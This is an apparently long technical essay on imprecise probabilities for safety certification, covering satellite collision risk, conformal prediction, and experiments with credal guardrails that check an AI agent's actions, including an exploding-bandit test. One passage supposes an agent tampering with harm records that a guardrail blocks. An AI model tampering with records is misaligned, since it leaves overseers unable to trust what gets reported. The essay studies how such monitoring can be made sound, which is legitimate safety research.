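Spreading probability evenly violates embedding for lists of outcomes, and it has a similar problem with continuous quantities. The forum essay *Should you go with your best guess?* uses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1. If every side length is equally likely, the probability of a side below one half is 1/2. If every face area is equally likely, it's 1/4, and if every volume is equally likely, it's 1/8. Using higher powers of the side length can bring the probability as close to zero as one likes.

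Complete ignorance seems to require the vacuous set, which contains every probability distribution. An upper probability of harm of 0.9 would exclude distributions that put the probability of harm at 0.95, and someone who knows nothing has no grounds for excluding them.

Defenders of the principle of indifference deny this. Keynes, who named the principle, said it requires equal probabilities where there is no positive ground for unequal ones. The cubes show that the principle needs a privileged description of the possibilities. One proposal discussed in the essay is to apply the principle only to whatever explains everything else, such as the initial conditions of fundamental particles. Even if that worked for physics, it would leave open how to spread probability over possible laws of nature, and it would be little help with a hospital robot.

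A better reply is that nobody is completely ignorant, and Martin concedes that people rarely know nothing about the quantity they're studying. A hospital knows the robot's weight and top speed, and it probably has records for similar machines. On this view, the evidential standard still applies, and the engineers should write down what they know.

Nobody can learn from the vacuous set or act on it, and some people reject it for that reason, but this is a poor argument about what the evidence supports. The essay makes the same point about ethics, where it calls choosing beliefs to get the desired decisions "motivated reasoning". A certifier who narrows a set because the bound was useless does much the same thing. A useless bound is a good reason to collect evidence or to state an assumption openly.

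Another complaint is that an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 replaces one arbitrary number with two. The essay accepts this. It argues that the boundary of a reasonable set is vague, like the boundary of "tall", and that any exact set only approximates it. The approximation is still less arbitrary than a single number. For a safety gate this is only a partial defence, because whether a robot passes can depend on where the vague upper boundary is drawn.

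### The case for sharp probabilities

Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) uses two bets on an uncertain hypothesis. The first loses \$10 if the hypothesis is true and wins \$15 if it's false. The second wins \$15 if it's true and loses \$10 if it's false, so taking both gains \$5 for certain. Anyone who values money linearly and assigns the hypothesis a single probability $p$ will want at least one of the bets, since the first is favourable when $p<0.6$ and the second when $p>0.4$. But someone whose probability runs from 0.1 to 0.8 could turn down each bet in turn, because each one loses on average under some distribution in the set. Elga finds no plausible decision rule that allows imprecise probabilities and explains why turning down both bets is a mistake.

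The usual reply is to judge whole plans. Refusing both bets is worse than taking both under every distribution, so nobody should plan to refuse both. Elga objects that a bet you have already declined shouldn't affect the value of the next. Whoever is right, the example shows how a gate that decides cases one at a time can go wrong. Suppose one software update lowers the probability of harm by 0.015 if the floor is wet and raises it by 0.010 if it's dry, while a second lowers it by 0.015 if the floor is dry and raises it by 0.010 if it's wet. A gate that rejects any update that might raise the risk will reject both, though together they lower the risk by 0.005 whether the floor is wet or dry.

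Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) relies on dilation. Somebody who knows whether a claim is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin lands with the claim showing. The claim is now true exactly when the coin landed heads, so if the claim's probability ran from 0 to 1 beforehand, the probability of heads now does too. White thinks this is absurd. Joyce replies that it is right, because someone who can't judge the claim can no longer judge the toss tied to it. His reply seems correct for a decision made after the toss.

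In *Knightian uncertainty a rejection of the MMEU rule*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares attacks the decision rule that often accompanies imprecise probabilities, which is to choose the option whose worst expected value over the set is highest. He describes a choice between two drawers in a box, which may be the better or the worse of two boxes. Drawer B pays \$2 in the worse box and \$10 in the better one. In the worse box, drawer A loses \$1,000 with probability 0.99 but has a prize large enough (more than about \$99,200) to give it the higher expected value. Someone who follows the rule assumes the worse box and opens drawer A, because the rule guards against uncertainty about which box it is but not against the likely loss within that box.

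A threshold on the upper probability of harm doesn't have this flaw. If losing \$1,000 counts as harm, drawer A's upper probability of harm is at least 0.99, so it fails.

Soares's other example poses a bigger problem for safety gates. A tennis match is over, and a friend has supplied a complicated logical sentence that is true exactly when Anabel won. One might say that the right probability is now either 0 or 1, without knowing which. Someone who adopts {0, 1} as their set and judges bets by the worst case will refuse to bet on either player, even at a billion to one in the bettor's favour. The same reasoning about a sensor ("it's either broken or it isn't") makes the bound vacuous for every fact that is already settled, regardless of the evidence about how often sensors break. An honest set should therefore contain the distributions that are reasonable given the evidence, rather than one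 for each way the facts could be.

Soares would build caution into the utilities by treating a serious loss as very bad. That's sensible when the probability is known, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether the probability of serious harm is 0.001 or 0.08.

*Should you go with your best guess?* answers several other arguments for using a single number. One is that people usually have some sense of which distributions in the set are more plausible, so they should weight them and take the average. The essay replies that the weights are open to the same doubts. If someone had good reasons for particular weights, the set would have been narrower to begin with.

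Skilled forecasters give precise probabilities for political events and do clearly better than chance, which a writer named Lewis takes as support for precise guesses elsewhere. According to the essay, precision can carry information in forecasting, but there is no known evidence that forecasters gain from unlimited decimal places, and for rare events an error in the third decimal place can obscure the information in the estimate. This matters for certificates because a forecaster whose estimates are good to within one percentage point can't tell a harm probability of $10^{-4}$ from one of $10^{-3}$.

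The essay prefers a rule called *maximality*, which rejects an option only if some alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Critics say this permits almost anything when the set is wide. The rule still rejects walking blindly into a road, since no reasonable distribution makes that safer than staying on the pavement. But a certifier who has to approve or reject a single robot gets little help when the rule permits both.

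### When worse data look safer

The philosophers mostly disagree about whether too much width is irrational. In satellite tracking, engineers have found that too little can be dangerous.

Suppose two satellites are about to pass each other, and they collide if their centres come within 10 m, their combined radius. Engineers measure the relative position at closest approach in two dimensions, with a normal error of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. Say the measurement indicates a direct hit. With a flat prior, the Bayesian distribution for the true relative position is a two-dimensional normal centred on zero. The probability that the true distance $r$ is below the combined radius $R$ is

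$$\int_0^R \frac{r}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}\,dr = 1-e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

For $R=10$ m, this is about 0.39 when the tracking error is 10 m, 0.005 when it's 100 m, and 0.00005 when it's 1,000 m. Once the error is much larger than the satellites, making it ten times worse lowers the computed probability a hundredfold, because the normal distribution spreads out and less of it falls inside the small disc where a collision happens.

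Suppose the satellites are going to collide, and the rule is to manoeuvre when the collision probability exceeds $10^{-4}$. With an error of 1,000 m, even a measurement of a direct hit gives a collision probability of only $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and any other measurement gives less, so no measurement could trigger a manoeuvre.

Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson (2019) show in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* that the problem is general. It affects any method, Bayesian or not, that turns data into a single continuous probability distribution over the unknown. For any confidence level short of certainty and any error rate below 1, there is a false statement to which the method gives at least that much confidence more often than that error rate. The proof uses a tiny region around the true value. A continuous distribution gives this region very little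 probability for nearly all data, so it gives the false statement "the truth is outside this region" a probability close to 1.

Commenters on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* find this unsurprising. One compares it to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would miss that circle. Another says that most pairs of satellites don't collide, so a low probability is the right answer for someone who knows almost nothing, just as it's safe to predict that you won't win the lottery.

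The lottery comparison works if engineers have records of how rarely such satellites collide, because those records are evidence for a low probability that they can put in the prior. The flat prior contains no such evidence. It gives a low probability of collision because it spreads probability over a large area, and that probability would be just as low if collisions were common. We also can't dismiss tiny regions as a technicality, because the positions that count as a collision form a tiny region.

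Martin also gives an example in which nothing is tiny. A straight line has intercept 0.3 and slope 0.1, so it crosses zero at $-3$. Across 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 noisy points each, Martin found that a standard Bayesian analysis often gives high probability to the false statement that the crossing is above $-1$, whatever level of confidence one requires. The current conjecture is that false confidence tends to arise when the question is about a nonlinear function of the unknowns, such as the ratio in this example or the distance in the orbital one.

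Practitioners know about the satellite problem. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, writing for NASA's collision-risk programme in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, acknowledge that the collision probability can produce a false sense of safety. According to Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, experienced analysts therefore use it only to pick out dangerous encounters and don't treat a low value as a guarantee. Balch wants a stricter test, quoted in C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020): "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision." A safety certificate has to meet Balch's test, since approval depends on a low probability being trustworthy.

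### A valid bound for the satellites

A procedure that always reports the interval from 0 to 1 is valid, as Martin points out, and it teaches nobody anything. But a valid procedure can do much better. Martin's construction starts by ranking each possible relative position $\theta$ by how well it fits the measurement $y$ compared with the best-fitting position. It then scores $\theta$ by how often data generated from $\theta$ would fit it as badly as the actual data do, or worse. With normal errors in two dimensions, the score works out as

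$$\pi_y(\theta)=e^{-\lVert y-\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The upper probability of a statement is the highest score among the positions that make it true, and the lower probability is one minus the upper probability of its negation. Here are the results for the two satellites:

| Tracking error | Bayesian, direct hit measured | Valid interval, direct hit measured | Bayesian, 500 m miss measured | Valid interval, 500 m miss measured |
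|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.39 | 0.39 to 1 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.005 to 1 | 0.00000002 | 0 to 0.000006 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.00005 to 1 | 0.00004 | 0 to 0.89 |

When the measurement indicates a direct hit, the Bayesian probability of a collision equals the *lower* probability. It shows how strongly the data support a collision, and noisy data support it weakly. A low value is therefore not a measure of safety, because it can reflect weak evidence for a collision rather than strong evidence against one.

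The bound is informative when the data are good enough. A measured miss distance of 500 m passes a threshold of $10^{-4}$ if the tracking error is 100 m and fails if it's 1,000 m. To pass, the measured distance must exceed the combined radius by about 4.3 times the tracking error, so it must be at least 439 m in the first case and 4,302 m in the second.

Bad data therefore lead to many manoeuvres, most of them unnecessary. A commenter on the false confidence post calls this "just the price of having poor data". Balch, Martin and Ferson propose a simpler rule of the same kind, in which operators draw an uncertainty region around each satellite and manoeuvre whenever the two regions overlap. If each region fails to contain its satellite with probability at most $\alpha$, at most a fraction $2\alpha$ of encounters end in collision.

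Cunen and colleagues get coverage with a single distribution. They build it for the distance alone, from how the measured distance varies, instead of deriving it from a distribution over positions. In their simulation the collision radius is 2.00 and the true distance is 1.99, so the satellites barely collide. As the noise grows, the Bayesian method gives a higher and higher probability of a miss. Their method puts that probability above 0.95 in only 5 per cent of data sets. In one case, with a measured distance of 5.00 and a noise level of 2.50, the Bayesian 90 per cent interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and excludes the true distance, while theirs runs from 0 to 8.63.

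They say there will "never be any false confidence" with such methods. That holds for statements that the distance is above or below some value, but the theorem still applies to other statements, such as that the distance is *not* within a tiny margin of 1.99. Their formula also gives a confidence of exactly 1 in a collision whenever the measurement shows a perfect direct hit, however noisy the instrument. This is consistent with coverage, because such measurements almost never occur, but it's hard to defend as a summary of what one noisy reading shows. The interval from 0.00005 to 1 describes the evidence better.

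### Conformal prediction

A valid procedure doesn't need a formula for the noise. Conformal prediction only compares the next observation with earlier ones. Caprio and colleagues illustrate it with 100 observations, of which 20 have the label A, 30 have B and 50 have C. They treat rarer labels as stranger. To find the upper probability that the next label is A, they assume it is A and count how many of the 101 labels are at least as strange. Those are the 20 earlier As and the new one, so the upper probability is 21/101. For B, the count includes the 20 As, the 30 earlier Bs and the new B, which gives 51/101. For C, it includes every label, which gives 1.

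| Next label | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 |
| A or B | 0 | 0.50 |
| B or C | 0.79 | 1 |

With a vacuous prior and the generalized Bayes rule, the interval in every row would still run from 0 to 1 after the same 100 observations. A vacuous prior stays vacuous, however much data we collect, under any method that fully meets Walley's consistency requirements for upper and lower probabilities. Caprio and colleagues conjecture that conformal prediction avoids this because it meets only some of those requirements.

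The information comes from *exchangeability*, the assumption that every reordering of the observations is equally probable. Under this assumption, if one of 101 deliveries causes harm, the chance that it comes last is 1/101. Exchangeability allows any mixture of outcomes, which is why no prior is necessary, but it rules out change over time. If the robot's brakes wear down, the next delivery isn't like the others and the guarantee no longer holds. Without exchangeability or something to replace it, past deliveries don't constrain the probability that the next one causes harm, and the honest interval is vacuous again. So by the evidential standard, the set is honest only if its author states the assumption and can defend it.

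Caprio and colleagues also conclude that the resulting set contains the true distribution, but this can't be right for every record. If the robot with a true harm rate of 0.01 completes 200 deliveries without harm, the conformal upper probability of harm is 1/201, or about 0.005, half the true rate. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of events, and the probability of 200 clean deliveries followed by a harmful one is about 0.0013, which is below 0.005. But a hospital that already has the clean record needs a bound for the next delivery, and 0.005 is false as that bound because the probability of harm is still 0.01.

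After $n$ observations, the upper probability of an outcome is at least $1/(n+1)$, because the count always includes the new observation. Meeting a threshold of $10^{-4}$ therefore requires at least 9,999 observations, even if none of them was harmful.

In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) assume credal sets that contain the true distribution for each input. Suppose such a set puts A between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. Then "A or B" is right with probability at least 0.9 for that particular input, not just on average across inputs. They show how to find the smallest prediction that is this reliable, and a narrower credal set never requires a larger prediction. Nobody can usually guarantee such credal sets, as they acknowledge, so they calibrate on examples where the true label distribution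 is known, for instance because many people labelled the same image. That works for images, but nobody has the true probability of harm for a delivery to calibrate against.

### How tight can a valid bound be?

Many different procedures are valid. In the three-label example, one could instead treat more common labels as stranger. The upper probabilities would then be 1 for A, 81/101 for B and 51/101 for C. This procedure is just as valid as the original, but if A is serious harm, its bound on the probability of that harm is 1, which is vacuous.

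Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, proposes a way to compare valid procedures. One chooses a penalty, such as the squared distance between a possible position and the true one, and finds its highest expected value over the credal set. Averaging this over the data that might have occurred gives the procedure's score, and lower is better. The calculation reduces to the confidence regions at each level. If $A_\alpha$ is the set of positions with a score of at least $\alpha$, the highest expected value of a penalty $f$ is

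$$\int_0^1 \sup_{\theta\in A_\alpha} f(\theta)\,d\alpha.$$

For the satellites, if the penalty is the squared distance from the measured position, the integral gives $2\sigma^2$, which is also the Bayesian expected value. So by this measure the valid set is no more spread out than the Bayesian distribution, and the two differ only on particular questions, such as whether the satellites will collide.

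More generally, the loss of precision from requiring validity disappears in large samples. Raner and Martin both report a theorem that, under standard regularity conditions, valid upper probabilities become as precise as the best classical methods. But those conditions include a correct statistical model, and large samples are seldom available for rare harms.

With little data, the best procedure depends on the question. Raner notes that a procedure can be efficient for one quantity and inefficient for a transformation of it. A certifier who cares only about collisions can use the method of Cunen and colleagues, which passes the $10^{-4}$ threshold at a measured distance of about 430 m when the tracking error is 100 m. Martin's construction needs 439 m, but it covers every statement about the satellites' relative position at once, including statements that somebody picks after looking at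 the data. The extra distance seems worthwhile for a certificate, since a developer could otherwise search the results for whichever harm looks least likely. Martin's construction doesn't protect against a developer who repeats the whole test and submits only the best run.

### Outcomes nobody listed

Both standards assume that the list of possible outcomes is complete. Suppose the robot's radio can disturb an infusion pump, and nobody has thought of this. If the list contains only collisions, falls and safe deliveries, no distribution over it gives the disturbed pump any probability. Even the vacuous set over that list is too narrow, because its distributions differ only in the probabilities they give to listed outcomes. The set still meets the evidential standard because it excludes no distribution over the list, and the validity condition covers only states in the model.

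Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that they make a "closed world assumption", meaning that the possible outcomes are fixed and known, and they hope to drop it in later work. Adding a label for "anything else" is a partial remedy. If none of 100 observations falls in that category, its conformal upper probability is 1/101, so one can bound the frequency of unforeseen outcomes without naming them.

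The label helps only if someone notices the surprise and classifies it correctly. If nurses attribute the pump's failure to a bad battery, the hospital records a safe delivery. Exchangeability is also least plausible for surprises, since they may come from something that didn't exist during the test, such as a new model of pump. Anyone computing the bound has to count every surprise as harmful, because they can't grade the severity of an outcome they haven't imagined.

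The false confidence post also mentions the option of reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". This is the contamination model again, so to meet a threshold of $10^{-4}$ the engineers would have to defend the claim that everything they haven't thought of has a combined probability of at most one in ten thousand.

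## Experiments that vary the width of the set

In a simulation, researchers know the true probability of harm, so they can widen a credal set in steps and count both the harms that a guardrail using the set allows and the safe actions it blocks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, with a guardrail that checks each of an AI agent's actions before the agent takes it.

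Bengio and colleagues' guardrail works from a list of theories, one of which has to be true. Each theory gives a probability to every possible observation and to harm from every possible action. They compare the list to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. If nine members are sure an action is safe and the tenth is sure it's harmful, the average probability of harm is 0.1, even if the tenth is right. The highest estimate can't understate the risk, because one member is right. But on a long list, some theory will predict harm from almost any action, so the guardrail has to drop theories that the data make implausible.

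### Which theories stay in the set

Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as observations come in. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from the heaviest to the lightest and control the width of the set with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A theory stays if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If $w_t(i_n)$ is the weight of the $n$th theory in the ranking after $t$ observations, the set is

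$$I^\alpha_t=\Big\{\,i_n : w_t(i_n)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}w_t(i_m)\Big\}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ only the heaviest theory remains, and lowering $\alpha$ can only add theories. Take four theories with weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, which give some action harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.05 and 0.4:

| $\alpha$ | Theories in the set | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 |
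| 0.1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.4 |

The weighted average over all four theories is 0.013. At $\alpha=0.1$ the upper probability is well below that, because the average includes the two theories that the set leaves out. A worst-case guardrail with a narrow set can therefore be less strict than one based on the weighted average.

### Why the true theory stays

Let $i^*$ be the true theory. When somebody observes $z$, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $i^*$ by $P^*(z)/M(z)$, where $P^*(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under the true theory and $M(z)$ is the weighted average of its probability under all the theories. The reciprocal, $1/w_t(i^*)$, is therefore multiplied by $M(z)/P^*(z)$. Since the observations really do come from the true theory, the expected value of this factor is

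$$\sum_{z:\,P^*(z)>0}P^*(z)\,\frac{M(z)}{P^*(z)}=\sum_{z:\,P^*(z)>0}M(z)\le 1.$$

So the reciprocal of the true theory's weight never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If a buyer had a probability greater than $\delta$ of multiplying their money by $1/\delta$, they could expect a profit by selling when that happened. By Ville's inequality, a standard result, the probability that the true theory's weight *ever* falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight $w_0(i^*)$ is at most $\delta$.

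The combined weight in the definition of the set can't exceed 1, so any theory with a weight of at least $\alpha$ is in the set. If $\alpha<\delta\,w_0(i^*)$, the true theory is therefore in the set throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $h_i(x)$ be the probability of harm that theory $i$ gives to action $x$. Whenever the true theory is in the set, the highest value in the set is at least as high as the true one:

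$$h_{i^*}(x)\ \le\ \max_{i\in I^\alpha_t}h_i(x).$$

This coverage guarantee holds for every step and every action at once, so checking the bound after each observation doesn't weaken it. The bound also holds when the agent changes its behaviour as it learns, whereas conformal prediction needs exchangeable observations.

Choosing $\alpha$ requires a lower limit on the prior weight of the true theory. If the list of theories is infinite, the weights have to shrink towards zero, so no single $\alpha$ works for every theory.

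Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require anyone to work out the set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight is at least $\delta\,w_0(i^*)$ throughout, so dividing the one by the other gives at least 1. It follows that

$$h_{i^*}(x)\ \le\ \frac{w_t(i^*)\,h_{i^*}(x)}{\delta\,w_0(i^*)}\ \le\ \sup_i\frac{w_t(i)\,h_i(x)}{\delta\,w_0(i^*)}.$$

A very small denominator can make the bound useless. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and $\delta=0.05$, the denominator is about 0.00005. If one theory has reached a weight of 0.5 and gives harm a probability of 0.01, the bound on the probability of harm is at least 102. The bound is true but useless, because a probability can't exceed 1.

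A simpler rule applies to independent observations from an unchanging distribution. The rule is to find the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and use that theory's harm probability as the bound. With enough data, the true theory has the most weight. Any theory with a higher product than the true theory must then have a higher harm probability, so the bound is sound from that point on. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so a user can't tell whether the bound is sound yet.

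### The exploding bandit

A bandit is a standard test problem, named after the slot machine, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and gets a random reward. Bengio and colleagues used ten arms. Each arm has a known row of ten digits, all 0 or 1, and the bandit as a whole has one hidden row of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of places where its row and the hidden row both have a 1, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden rows is a theory, and all the theories start with equal weights.

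The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a fixed limit. The limit is the average reward that one would expect from the best arm, which works out at about 4.1. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Four guardrails decided which arms the agent could pull:

| Guardrail | Refuses an arm if this exceeds the threshold |
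|---|---|
| Plausible set | The upper probability of an explosion over the set |
| Single cautious theory | The probability under the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability |
| Average | The weighted average over all theories |
| Cheating | The true probability, which no real guardrail would know |

An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail refused every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes.

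With $\alpha$ near 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely refused anything and the agent died often. The added risk increased reward up to a point, but with a threshold of 0.1 and a high $\alpha$, the agent died so early that it lost reward as well. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even when the threshold was lenient. At intermediate values, the guardrail behaved much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The rule that uses a single cautious theory was about as conservative as the plausible-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$, although this bandit breaks the assumptions behind the single-theory rule.

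Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent died often at a threshold of 0.1, because a risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps gives a total risk of about 0.93. Some of the deaths therefore come from the threshold rather than the width of the set.

What value of $\alpha$ would the theorem require here? Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee needs

$$\alpha<\frac{0.05}{1024}\approx 0.00005.$$

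The guaranteed coverage is $1-1024\,\alpha$, which is already negative at $\alpha=0.001$ and is −511 at $\alpha=0.5$. Bengio and colleagues mention that the guarantee can be negative. At the middle values of $\alpha$, where the guardrail let the agent earn something, the theorem gives no assurance, so the results there are only an observation about this particular bandit.

Before any data, all the theories have equal weight, so by the set's definition the $n$th theory stays only if $n\le 1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the set starts with ten of the 1,024 theories, chosen by the tie-breaking rule. It excludes the other 1,014 even though no evidence counts against them, so it isn't honest by the evidential standard.

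At $\alpha=0.00005$ the set starts with all 1,024 theories. In one of them, the hidden row is all ones, so an arm's average reward is the number of ones in its row. Under that theory, an arm with three ones explodes with probability 0.13 and an arm with two ones with probability 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail therefore permits only arms with at most two ones. In about 57 per cent of episodes none of the ten arms qualifies, and the episode ends before the first pull.

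More data would help, but the episodes are short. A theory that gets one hidden digit wrong misjudges the average reward by 1 on every arm that uses that digit. Each pull of such an arm lowers the theory's weight relative to the true theory's by a factor of about 1.6 (geometric mean). Dropping the theory at $\alpha=0.00005$ takes about 20 such pulls, and each episode has only 25 steps. In a longer run, a guardrail with a real guarantee might permit much more than it did here.

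### How tight the bound is

To measure the bound directly, Bengio and colleagues let an agent pull arms at random for another 10,000 episodes, with no refusals and no deaths. They counted how often the upper probability over the set was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. For larger values of $\alpha$ this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees.

They also looked separately at actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. For large $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated this probability. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less. Anyone testing a guardrail should therefore report how often the bound holds for dangerous actions, since an average over all actions can hide failures on the actions the guardrail is meant to stop.

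The limit on how far the true theory's weight can fall can't be improved without knowing more about the theories on the list. For example, two theories might differ only in the probability they assign to the first observation, with the true theory assigning 0.05 and the other assigning 1. If the observation occurs, the true theory's weight falls to roughly a twentieth of its earlier value and never recovers, because the two theories make the same predictions from then on.

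### Overcaution

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is limiting how far the bound overestimates harm. A theory can agree with the truth about everything the agent has done so far and still predict harm from an action nobody has tried, and no amount of data on past actions will count against it. The guardrail makes the problem permanent, because blocking the action prevents the observation that would have shown the action was harmless.

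They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's 2020 work on pessimism about unknown unknowns. Each safe demonstration lowers the weight of theories that predicted harm from it. This seems promising for routine work, but it would help less with an agent meant to do things no mentor can do.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that such guardrails will improve as computers do, since more computing power brings estimated weights closer to the exact ones. That would reduce calculation errors, which may be numerous because finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the weights. But a theory that predicts harm from an untried action keeps its weight even when the calculation is exact.

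The same insensitivity to data can be useful. Suppose one theory describes when harm *occurs* and another when harm is *recorded*, and they agree about everything else. While the recording works, observations can't distinguish them, so their relative weights stay at their prior values. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to be in the set, whereas a guardrail that kept only the theory with the most weight might have dropped the true one. If, under the true theory, tampering with the records is harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt, before there is any evidence of what tampering looks like.

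### Width as a setting in image classifiers

Newer methods for classifiers keep every model that fits the training data at least $\alpha$ times as well as the best model does, and they don't need a list of theories with prior weights. This $\alpha$ is defined differently from the one in the bandit, but lowering it also widens the set. At 1 only the best-fitting model remains, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the set includes almost every model.

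In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) build such sets from one trained classifier with little computation. They raise or lower the classifier's score for a single class, for all images at once, until the fit to the training data has fallen to the fraction $\alpha$. The probabilities at the two ends become the interval for that class. On small photographs that many people had labelled, lowering $\alpha$ made the sets contain the distribution of human labels more often but widened the intervals. A user could pick almost any point on this trade-off, while several rival methods reached only part of it.

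They also tested whether the sets reveal unfamiliar images. The classifier had learned ten kinds of object, and the test mixed in photographs of house numbers. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
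| Score | 0.478 | 0.303 | 0.415 | 0.744 | 0.854 | 0.885 | 0.894 |

When nearly every distribution is in the set, the uncertainty is about the same for every image, so it carries no information. At $\alpha=1$, the set should be a single distribution with no width, so the small width in the last column probably comes from small numerical errors. This method trained 6 to 14 times faster than methods that train ten models, but four of the five rival methods scored higher on the house numbers.

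The overall width of the sets may matter less than which cases get wide sets. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026) make the width depend on how many training examples are similar to the case in hand. They trained classifiers on images of blood cells and then showed them breast scans. One method based on ten models scored 0.043, which means it was nearly always more uncertain about the blood cells than about the breast scans. The decalibration method scored 0.095 and the new method 0.983. A certifier who noticed the problem with the first two methods and lowered $\alpha$ would widen the sets for blood cells too, and might not add the missing width for breast scans.

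Löhr and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ while corrupting medical images with increasing severity. With $\alpha$ near 0, the classifier gave every diagnosis nearly the same probability, which kept the worst losses down but greatly raised the average loss. With $\alpha=1$, it had the lowest average loss on clean images, but its losses grew quickly as the corruption increased. The best width therefore depends on how much the conditions of use differ from the training data, which is hard to know in advance.

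### Sepsis and a shortcut

Löhr and colleagues tested their credal method in a simulated hospital, where it chose whether to send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carried a penalty of 20, and admitting a healthy one carried a penalty of 8. The training data included only about six patients from an unusual group with sepsis. Compared with a standard classifier, the credal method reduced the average penalty in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97.

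When Löhr and colleagues applied the same decision rule to other cautious methods, using either a single model or credal sets from an ensemble, nearly every patient went to intensive care and the average cost was roughly three times the standard classifier's. This is excessive caution, like that of a robot that never moves. Once the training data included 30 of the unusual patients instead of six, the cautious methods performed about equally well.

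In their driving task, a car can take a short route through three hazardous cells, each with a crash probability of 0.1, or a long, safe detour. The short route has the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14, but the car crashes on 27 per cent of drives. The planner has only a fixed set of past observations. If a cell has had $k$ visits and no crashes, the upper probability of a crash there is $1-\alpha^{1/k}$. Discarding priors that gave a clean record too low a probability leads to the same formula. With $\alpha=0.15$, the upper probability is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

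The credal planner took the detour whether the hazardous cells had one visit each or fifty, and never crashed. A planner that was equally averse to bad outcomes but used a single estimate drove into the hazard when there were few recorded visits, because it had no recorded crashes and so estimated the risk as zero. On a larger map, this second planner kept taking the shortcut until each hazardous cell had around 90 visits. Avoiding the hazard reduced the credal planner's expected reward by about a third on the small map and 3 per cent on the large one.

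The design favours the credal planner, however. Every safe cell had 1,000 visits, which kept the upper probability of a crash on the whole detour at 0.046. With 20 clean visits per cell, it would have been 0.91, and the detour would have seemed very dangerous too. The map also had no safe shortcut with few visits, which is where a wide set causes problems. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can provide a formal guarantee.

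### An infra-Bayesian agent

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, combines ordinary probabilities with Knightian uncertainty and judges each policy by its worst case. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working learning agent based on this theory. They compared a set of two possibilities with single priors, so their experiments show the effect of using a set but not how that effect grows as the set widens.

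Aryal and colleagues' main test has two arms. One gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "safe" world there is nothing else to learn. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 (the reported losses imply 1 per cent per pull). The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents need one, and they were given either a correct or a badly wrong figure. *Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the truth.

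| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
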